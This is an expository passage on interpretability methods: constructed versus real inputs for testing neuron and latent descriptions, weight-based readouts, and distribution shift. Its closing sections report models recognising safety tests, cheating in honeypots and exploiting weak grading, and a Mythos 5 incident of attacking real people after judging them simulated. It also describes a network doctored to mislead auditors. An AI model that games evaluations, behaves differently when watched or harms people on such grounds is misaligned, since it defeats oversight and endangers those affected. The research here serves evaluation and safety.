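Optimisation searches for the inputs that activate a unit most. Generative models are better suited to testing a particular description, because they can produce many inputs that fit it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used this approach to check descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 top-scoring descriptions, which had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real activations.

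For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each. These sentences reveal false alarms, where text fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. To find misses, the researchers searched a large body of real text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

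The descriptions tested were the best-scoring 0.6% of all those GPT-4 had written, yet only 64% of the inputs that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron, described as detecting days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The descriptions were still much more accurate than descriptions assigned to neurons at random, with an average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, of 0.56 compared with 0.00.

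Huang and colleagues show how a bad description could have earned a good score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The score used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that it appears in at least one of the five random passages is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵), so the mistake will almost never affect the score. The mistake is obvious in a constructed test where half of the sentences contain "2001".

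The test counts any activation above zero, so some of the misses may be weak activations that matter little. The original scores had almost no correlation with the F1 scores (−0.1), but all the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate.

They also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model used. For example, they took activations from a prompt about one number and inserted them while the model processed another. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons picked out by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as replacing those of random neurons. Selecting neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept worked much better. Constructed inputs can make a description more accurate, but finding out whether the model uses the neuron requires an intervention.

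*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar test for image networks. A text-to-image model generates pictures from a description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on a varied set of real photographs. One measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a real photograph does. Another is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. If activations average 1 on the photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3 on the generated pictures, this score is 4.

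Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output units, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. On four networks, the average AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random names. Generated pictures activated these units slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. These results are good evidence that the test works for familiar objects, but weaker evidence that it works for inner units, which may respond to things that have no everyday name.

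They then compared three methods for describing inner units in six networks. The average AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT and from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. MILAN often gave vague descriptions such as "white areas", which an image generator can't easily draw. Its low scores may therefore partly reflect the generator's limits, although Kopf and colleagues argue that a good description should be easy to understand. Generators can also lack concepts that were missing from their training data, so this approach can have the same gaps as a fixed dataset.

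A high score on this test doesn't mean that a description is complete. Suppose a researcher describes a unit as a boat detector, but it also responds to tractors. Generated pictures of boats will all activate it. If tractors appear in 1% of the real photographs and activate the unit more than boats do, the AUROC is still 0.99. To discover the response to tractors, someone has to look at the real photographs that activate the unit more than the generated pictures do, or think to generate pictures of tractors.

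### Reading a unit's effect from the weights

In large networks, individual weights are rarely easy to interpret, but researchers can often use them to calculate how a unit affects the output.

In its last step, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a list of numbers for that token. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) apply this step directly to the direction that a neuron or latent adds. Their method, VocabProj, doesn't require finding a text that activates the neuron or latent. Suppose a latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the numbers for "game" are (2, 1) and those for "tax" are (−1, 0). Ignoring a normalisation step, the latent changes the score for "game" by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and the score for "tax" by −0.6, so it promotes "game"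 and suppresses "tax".

Their other method, TokenChange, artificially raises the latent's activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which token scores change most. This requires some text, but the text doesn't have to activate the latent by itself. In both methods, GPT-4o mini turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on top-activating examples were usually better for predicting which inputs activate a feature, while output-based descriptions were usually better for predicting how the feature changes the model's text. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both. One feature was active on text about business competition but promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war". Describing only its inputs or only its outputs would have been misleading. VocabProj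 also needs relatively little computation. For Gemma 2 2B's neurons, it took about 1/140 of the computation needed to search even a fairly small sample of text for top-activating examples.

Reading weights also has limits. VocabProj can only describe effects that tokens can express, so it may fail on a feature that tracks position in a sentence. It also does worse in early layers, whose output passes through much more computation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) presents a method that needs no dataset for transcoders, sparse models that imitate a block of neurons instead of rebuilding its activations. The method doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders, and it poorly captures features that depend on context. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies weight-based analysis to the image model CLIP.

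Predictions from weights therefore need testing too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a latent's expected effect from its weights, then removes the latent to see if the effect disappears. This kind of test can confirm what the latent does when active, but finding out when it becomes active still requires inputs.

### Activating dead latents

Dead latents are a good way to test whether constructed inputs can find what a dataset misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents listed as dead on Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, from autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They used VocabProj and TokenChange to guess each latent's subject. For each latent, Google's Gemini model then wrote 150 sentences to match the guess, and the researchers made another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining the tokens that the two methods had listed. They counted a latent as revived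 if any of these inputs activated it.

They revived 491 latents in the residual stream (reported as 62%) and 85 in the MLP layers (reported as 9.1%). These percentages imply totals of about 792 and 934 latents, or 1,726 combined, but they describe 1,850 latents split equally between the two types. With 925 of each, the residual stream rate would be 53%. The discrepancy doesn't change the main finding that many latents listed as dead can become active.

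It is less clear that these latents matter. In 423 of the 576 successes (73%), the input was just the start-of-text marker followed by one other token. Such inputs are rare in normal use. A sentence written by Gemini activated a latent in only 70 cases (12% of the successes and about 4% of all the latents sampled).

Some of those 70 are convincing, though. One latent promoted tokens that suggested video games and their players, and it activated on a line somebody might well write about player agency and branching narratives. For the others, a useful control would be to try each latent's inputs on unrelated dead latents. If the inputs activated those latents about as often, the revival would mostly show that short, odd sequences activate many latents, regardless of subject.

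### The case for real data

One objection to constructed inputs is that they may never occur. An image that no camera would produce could distract a researcher who wants to know how a network handles photographs. There is good evidence that this is a problem in practice.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate part of an image network. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a guide, participants saw images that activated that part very strongly, which were either real photographs or optimised images. In most conditions they also saw images that activated it very little. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

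| Guide images | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One high, second experiment | 73% | About 65% |

Optimised images clearly helped, but less than photographs did. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs in the first experiment. Experts did no better than lay participants, so unfamiliarity with optimised images probably doesn't explain the gap.

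This is strong evidence that photographs are better for predicting responses to other photographs from the same collection, which is all the test measured. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on natural images by arguing that people mostly want to understand how networks handle them. But the guide and test images all came from ImageNet, so a pattern that holds only there, like many of those in BERT, would still have helped people predict the responses. The study also used only extreme activations and one optimisation method, from 2017.

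Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network can be altered so that its optimised images are misleading. In their network, one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images with 99.5% accuracy and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use this trick to mislead an auditor.

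Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether an unmodified network also processes optimised images and photographs differently. If the optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in the last third. They conclude that optimised images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

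They also prove that finding better maxima can't fix this in general. Suppose a researcher knows which image gives a unit its highest activation, 1, and which gives the lowest, 0. Two units could share these extreme images even if one gives 0.9 to almost every other image and the other gives 0.1. Without knowing more about the unit, the prediction for a new image with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which could be wrong by up to 0.5. This is a worst-case result, and real units may be more regular. Top-activating examples from a dataset have the same weakness, since they also show only an extreme.

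The doctored network shows that optimised images can misrepresent a unit's ordinary behaviour, but also that a dataset can miss some of what a unit does. The photographs correctly show how the unit responds to photographs, and the doughnut shows that it responds differently to other inputs. In a second construction, Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive on all the training images but take over during optimisation. Anyone who studied that network only with photographs would classify those units as dead.

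### Choosing inputs for the purpose

Researchers should rely mostly on real data to describe how a network behaves in ordinary use. It contains the combinations and proportions that occur there, so a researcher can estimate how often a description is right. Constructed inputs can't provide that estimate, because their proportions depend on whoever or whatever made them. If Huang and colleagues had requested half as many sentences containing "2001", the same neuron would have had a different false-alarm rate on the whole set.

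When searching for failures, one example is enough to show that a model has a flaw. If adding a fork to a picture makes a classifier label it "cicada", the flaw is real even if a researcher added the fork. An attacker can also choose inputs that ordinary users would never send, so the rarity of a failure offers little protection. It therefore helps to test inputs unlike those in the dataset, provided that somebody could produce them.

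A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a network contains a trigger, and uses a method that would recognise it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is still 6%, or (0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9). For a style trigger, which none of the methods could find, it would remain at about 10%. Casper and colleagues' style triggers worked up to 100% of the time, so a search with the wrong tools can miss even a very reliable failure.

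### Combining real and constructed inputs

Real inputs can help researchers interpret constructed ones. Casper and colleagues' SNAFUE method first optimises ten patches that make the network give a chosen wrong answer. It then searches 265,457 real images for those that produce similar activations, tests the 300 closest and keeps the ten that work best. Using this method, they found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make a network answer "carton", which they attribute to bias in the training data. Each picture is ordinary, but a dataset is unlikely to contain that combination.

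SNAFUE also gives some idea of how often a failure found by optimisation has a natural counterpart. The researchers tried it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, and the best real patch worked at least half the time in 963 of them. They then tried to make the network mistake pictures of clothing for vehicles or other traffic-related objects. Optimised patches usually worked more than half the time, but only one of 1,000 real patches did. An optimised failure between very different classes may therefore be hard to reproduce with ordinary objects, though an attacker could still print the optimised patch.

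*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines them in another way. It gives a model real images with high and low activations for a feature, along with versions rebuilt after weakening or strengthening that feature. The model has to describe a property that fits both the real images and the changes. The paper then tests the description by using it to predict which of two images activates the feature more.

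A researcher studying a single unit can apply the same idea with modest resources. After describing the unit's behaviour on real inputs, they can use a language model to write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a question about the meaning of a song and the same question about a poem. People should check a sample of these pairs, because the model may misinterpret the description. Optimising inputs under two or three different regularisers also helps, because a pattern that appears under only one of them may come from that regulariser.

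If a constructed input activates the unit unexpectedly, the next step is to look for real inputs like it. Suppose the unit is thought to detect questions about songs, but a constructed sentence that opens with a date also activates it. The researcher can search 10,000 user messages for sentences that open with a date. If such sentences activate the unit in 50 messages, the description is wrong on at least 0.5% of the messages and needs changing. If the search finds no such sentences, and the messages are a random sample of what users send, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.03% on the share of messages that contain them.

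The response to dates belongs in the description either way, because users of the next product may write differently. The researcher could report that across 10,000 user messages the unit was active only on song questions, and that it also responds to constructed sentences that open with a date, a kind of sentence absent from those messages.

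## Comparison with distribution shift in benchmark testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. This score can fall when researchers test the same model on new data. A wrong description of a unit is partly the same problem. But people who use benchmarks have ways to detect and even predict the fall, some of which have no counterpart yet in the study of internals.

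### What happens to scores on new data

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original procedures closely, so models should have handled the shift easily. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

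Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older models did. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had spent years choosing models that happened to do well on the old test sets, because the newest models would then have lost the most. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point of improvement on an old test set went with more than one point on the new one. For example, an older model might score 70% on the old set and 58% on the new one, while a newer model scores 80% and 69%, a gain of ten points on the old set and eleven on the new one.

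Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar patterns in *Accuracy on the Line*, which covers many more models and kinds of shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data and, after rescaling the axes, found that the points often lay close to a line. Exceptions included some artificially corrupted images. Where the points do lie close to a line, someone choosing between two image classifiers can trust their ranking on familiar data, even if neither score is right for the new data. They can also estimate another model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

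### Language models in tests and in use

For language models, one important shift is between tests and ordinary use, or production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the success rates of six models at OpenAI in safety tests with their success rates on similar decisions in production. In the tests, an AI agent working on a long task encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

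All six models did worse in the tests than in production. The opposite happened with ImageNet, where the familiar benchmark overstated performance. A developer therefore can't correct for the shift by lowering every test score.

A small change in a test's wording can change how far apart two models score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer peralice, describes an experiment with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less with either wording, but the gap between the models grew from 23 percentage points to 46.

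The ranking may not hold under a larger distribution shift. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't built as a trap. peralice suspects that outside honeypots it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, so they don't refute the regularity found with image classifiers, but they are a reason not to assume that it extends to language models' behavior.

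### Probes and descriptions of units

A probe is a classifier, so its failure on new data is an ordinary case of distribution shift. Its inputs are activations instead of photographs, but each input still has a label that researchers can check the probe's prediction against. Fomin's probe for attacks on language models did worse on held-out datasets, which is much the same problem as the drop on ImageNet. The usual remedies also apply, such as testing on data from several sources and collecting labelled examples from the new source.

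Distribution shift is harder to notice in descriptions of units than in benchmark results, mostly because of how researchers use the descriptions. Suppose a researcher has a classifier that recognises questions about songs, and has also named a neuron "song questions" after reading its top examples from Quora. A colleague then supplies 1,000 sentences from another source. The researcher labels them and finds that the classifier's accuracy is 75% instead of 90%. For the neuron, the researcher sorts the sentences by activation and reads the top ten, which all open with dates. This produces a second description as tidy as the first, with no visible sign of error. If the colleague had never supplied the sentences, the first description would have stayed in the records unchallenged.

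Descriptions of neurons can be tested against correct answers, and in one respect they are easier to test than classifiers. Someone has to decide whether a photograph shows a dog, but a researcher can find out whether a neuron is active just by running the network. Human judgement is still needed to decide whether a sentence fits the description. With both pieces of information, the researcher can count hits, misses and false alarms, and calculate a score that can fall.

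Even a perfect score wouldn't prove a claim such as "this direction is the network's concept of honesty", because the claim is also about how later layers use the direction.

Neither kind of failure is immediately obvious, since a classifier can be confident and wrong. But users can see a classifier's mistakes, and someone who searches their photographs for dogs and gets cats will notice. A wrong description of the network's internals doesn't change its output, so users won't notice the error. It affects whoever later relies on the description, for instance to remove an unwanted behaviour by switching off a neuron. If the behaviour continues, they may well blame the method of switching off the neuron rather than the description.

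Distribution shift can also affect benchmark scores and descriptions of neurons in different ways. An image classifier whose accuracy drops from 80% to 69% still does the same job, but succeeds less often. In the BERT experiment, the description of neuron 221 changed from songs to dates, and it makes little sense to measure that change in percentage points. But a description can also lose accuracy gradually. If the neuron responds to both subjects, the description "song questions" becomes less accurate as the share of sentences with dates rises. A benchmark score can also change its meaning. If a model is told that a honeypot is a test, a 7% cheating rate may measure how it behaves when told about a test, while the developer wanted to know how often it cheats.

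Descriptions of units also seem to have no equivalent of the line that relates benchmark scores across datasets. A good score on one dataset has been a poor predictor of the score on another, both for the neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues named and for the latents that Heindrich and colleagues chose.

One possible reason is that all the models on a benchmark answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Each unit, however, has its own description, with its own mistakes. If those mistakes involve inputs that the first dataset lacks, ten descriptions could all score 100% on that dataset and anything from 0% to 100% on the second. The first scores would then be no help in ranking them. Scoring a few hundred descriptions on several pairs of datasets and plotting the results would test this.

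Access to a model's internals allows some remedies that are unavailable to someone who sees only its answers. A researcher can optimise an input to activate a unit, use the weights to calculate the unit's effect on the output, or replace its activation and see what changes. They can also check whether activations on new data fall in the same region as activations on the old data, which gives some warning of a shift before the new data are labelled.

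On the other hand, the main remedy for a classifier that fails on new data is to train it further, and that doesn't help when a description of a network fails. The network wasn't wrong about the dates. More training would change the network the researcher is trying to describe, and they would have to start again.

### Whether dataset bias defeats the purpose

Bolukbasi and colleagues regard their effect as slightly different from a model's failure to transfer, which seems right for what they did. They weren't counting BERT's mistakes, and the reader's conclusion about the neuron failed to transfer. "Songs" may still be a good account of the neuron within the region where Quora questions lie.

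The distinction matters less once a description has to predict activations. The description then has an error rate on each dataset, and the total variation bound applies to that rate just as it does to a classifier's. Researchers can't use the bound until the description makes predictions that can be wrong.

Casper and colleagues are more critical of tools that depend on a dataset. For them, the special value of studying internals, compared with using a test set, is the chance to learn about unfamiliar inputs, so they consider these tools limited in exactly the cases that justify studying internals.

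They add that such a tool may not be worth the trouble on familiar inputs, because a user who already has the data may learn as much or more by looking at how the network handles it. They cite an earlier experiment in which methods that highlight the important parts of an input did worse than studying example inputs.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues more generally that the word "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, a bank could check whether its lending model treats two groups alike by comparing the model's decisions on similar applicants, without looking at its neurons. According to Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021), Krishnan also warns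 that explaining what caused a network's answer doesn't necessarily give a reason for it, just as people don't justify an opinion by describing which of their neurons fired.

Together, these arguments suggest that inspecting the data may be less work than using dataset-based methods when inputs are familiar, and that the methods may lack relevant data when inputs are unfamiliar.

There are two reasons to think the position is less hopeless than that. First, activations can contain information that the answers leave out, even on the same inputs. Suppose every dog in a collection stands on grass and a classifier always answers "dog". The answers don't reveal which of the two it relies on. But if the channel that most affects the answer is active over the grass and inactive over the animal, the researcher has a good reason to suspect grass. (A tester without access to the internals could cover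 the grass and see whether the answer changes. Krishnan would presumably recommend trying that first.)

Second, networks often reuse their parts, as with Anthropic's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and the attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit. In those cases, findings on familiar data were informative about unfamiliar data. Casper and colleagues are right that the dataset can't guarantee this, and it is hard to know when to expect it.

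### A condition under which findings carry over

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a condition under which a conclusion from one distribution provably holds on another. It starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald observed so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue, but the two conclusions imply different colors after that date.

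Image classifiers have the same problem. If the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph, a network may learn to tell cats from dogs whatever the pixel's color, or it may learn a rule that gives the correct answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules classify every training photograph correctly, but on photographs with a yellow pixel the first is always right and the second is always wrong.

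Aaronson and colleagues prefer the rule that depends on fewer features, and they call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k. "Green" depends only on what the object is, while "grue" also depends on the date. The theorem requires the two distributions to match on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. The distributions can differ in any way on everything else.

This works because whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. If those features have the same joint distribution in both places, the rules disagree equally often in both. Separately, the sample must be large enough to ensure that a rule with no mistakes on the sample makes few mistakes overall.

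For a unit, the true rule is the condition under which it is active, and the learned rule is the researcher's description of that condition. Suppose there are 1,000 possible descriptions, each saying that the unit is active when one particular feature is present. With 1,000 candidates, the correction from the cancer example replaces the 3 in the rule of three with ln(1,000/0.05), or 9.9. After testing the descriptions on about 990 independent inputs, the researcher can be 95% confident that any description with no mistakes is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. With a million possible descriptions, 1,680 inputs are enough, so having many features to choose from is not much of an obstacle.

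A unit that depends on many features at once is a bigger problem. If the description can be any rule about any three of the 1,000 features, the same calculation gives about 2,750 inputs. For any rule about 20 of them, it gives about 73 million, because 20 features can be present or absent in over a million combinations and an arbitrary rule could treat each combination differently. Real units don't follow arbitrary rules, so they should need far fewer inputs. Still, a unit that responds to a single feature is much safer to study than a polysemantic one.

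The condition also clarifies what counts as a similar dataset. Two collections of photographs may have no image in common, which gives them a total variation distance of 1, and still satisfy the condition. But the features have to match jointly. In the earlier example of the unit that detects sky, planes were equally common in both sets of images, and so was sky. Comparing the sets one feature at a time would therefore have shown no difference. The description "plane" still worked on only one of them, because the sets differed in how often planes and sky occurred together.

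Matching only on the features in the true rule isn't enough either. Suppose a unit responds to one feature, and a second feature is absent from the whole dataset. The description "active when exactly one of the two is present" then fits the dataset perfectly, but it is wrong on any input that contains the second feature. The theorem excludes this case because it also requires matching on the features in the description, so the new data would have to lack the second feature too.

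Neural networks rarely give each feature its own unit, so Aaronson and colleagues prove a second version about directions. If the true rule and the learned one both depend only on a few directions, the distributions have to match only along those. This may help explain why Yoo and Skapars' deception probe transferred better when they restricted it to a few well-chosen components. Each component they left out was one fewer direction along which the datasets had to match. When no rule fits perfectly, a weaker guarantee holds, with extra terms for the remaining errors.

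Researchers don't know which features a unit depends on, since that is what they are trying to find out. They do know which features their own description uses, and they can compare two datasets on those. For the unit itself they can only collect evidence, for example by changing one property of an input at a time and checking whether the activation changes. They therefore can't use the theorem to prove a description correct, but they can use it to narrow the search, because a difference between datasets matters only if it involves a feature that the unit depends on or the description uses. If a researcher has edited the typeface in hundreds of varied images and the unit's activation has never changed, a new dataset with different typefaces is a minor worry.

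### Models that recognise tests

Whether an input looks like a test can differ between test data and real use. Like the red pixel, this feature is often the same for every input in the test set, and a model can learn to respond to it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article about the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recognise tests.

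If a model shows signs of considering that it is being tested in about 96% of runs, a clean result is hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 independent runs contain no harmful action. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful action is probably below 0.3% for runs like these. But only about 40 of the runs show no sign that the model considered a test, and for those the limit is 7.5%. Even the 40 may be misleading, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and because these runs were probably unusual in other ways.

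Considering the possibility isn't the same as acting on it. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the test was for made a large one. The correct objective and an incorrect one moved the success rate in opposite directions, and the models that most often stated a wrong objective tended to have the largest gaps between tests and production. In that study the damage seems to have come from wrong guesses about what the tester wanted. Fable 5.2, by contrast, changed its behaviour when the added line said only that the benchmark measured how agents behave. (That line arguably hints at the objective, so the two results may be closer than they look.)

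Measurements of internals have the same weakness, because the network computes its activations from the same input. If the input looks like a test, the activations will reflect that, along with whatever the model does differently as a result. A deception probe trained on staged scenarios may partly detect staging. An autoencoder trained on such transcripts gets no training signal to learn a latent for something the model represents only when the stakes appear real.

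Circuit analysis could miss the model's recognition that it is being tested, because replacing activations with their averages hides any component that is equally active on every prompt. A component that signals a test could make the model behave well on all the prompts and still look irrelevant. The researcher would need prompts on which the signal is absent, which are difficult to write.

Reading a model's internals can still reveal that it recognizes a test when it doesn't say so. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts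 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether these choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. It also can't be compared directly with AISI's 96%, which counts runs where the model considered the possibility of a test at all. The readouts may work less well on subtle tests if researchers developed them on obvious ones, in which case the true share could be higher.

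Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during an AISI test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test could do real damage. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

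The most useful evidence about good behaviour comes from comparing tasks that differ only in whether they look like a test. A researcher can run the same tasks with and without cues such as the added line about a benchmark, and record the model's actions and activations. This would show which units respond to the cue and whether a probe's threshold holds in both conditions. The researcher could then weaken the activation direction that best separates the two conditions and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

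That direction would also come from a particular dataset, and it might capture the wording of the cues better than it captures the model's belief that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with production avoids having to invent realistic inputs, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly. Developers with permission to use the data could do the same for internals by measuring the same probes and latents on tests and on comparable real tasks. Outside researchers usually have no such data, so they depend on developers to make the comparison or publish enough for others to make it.
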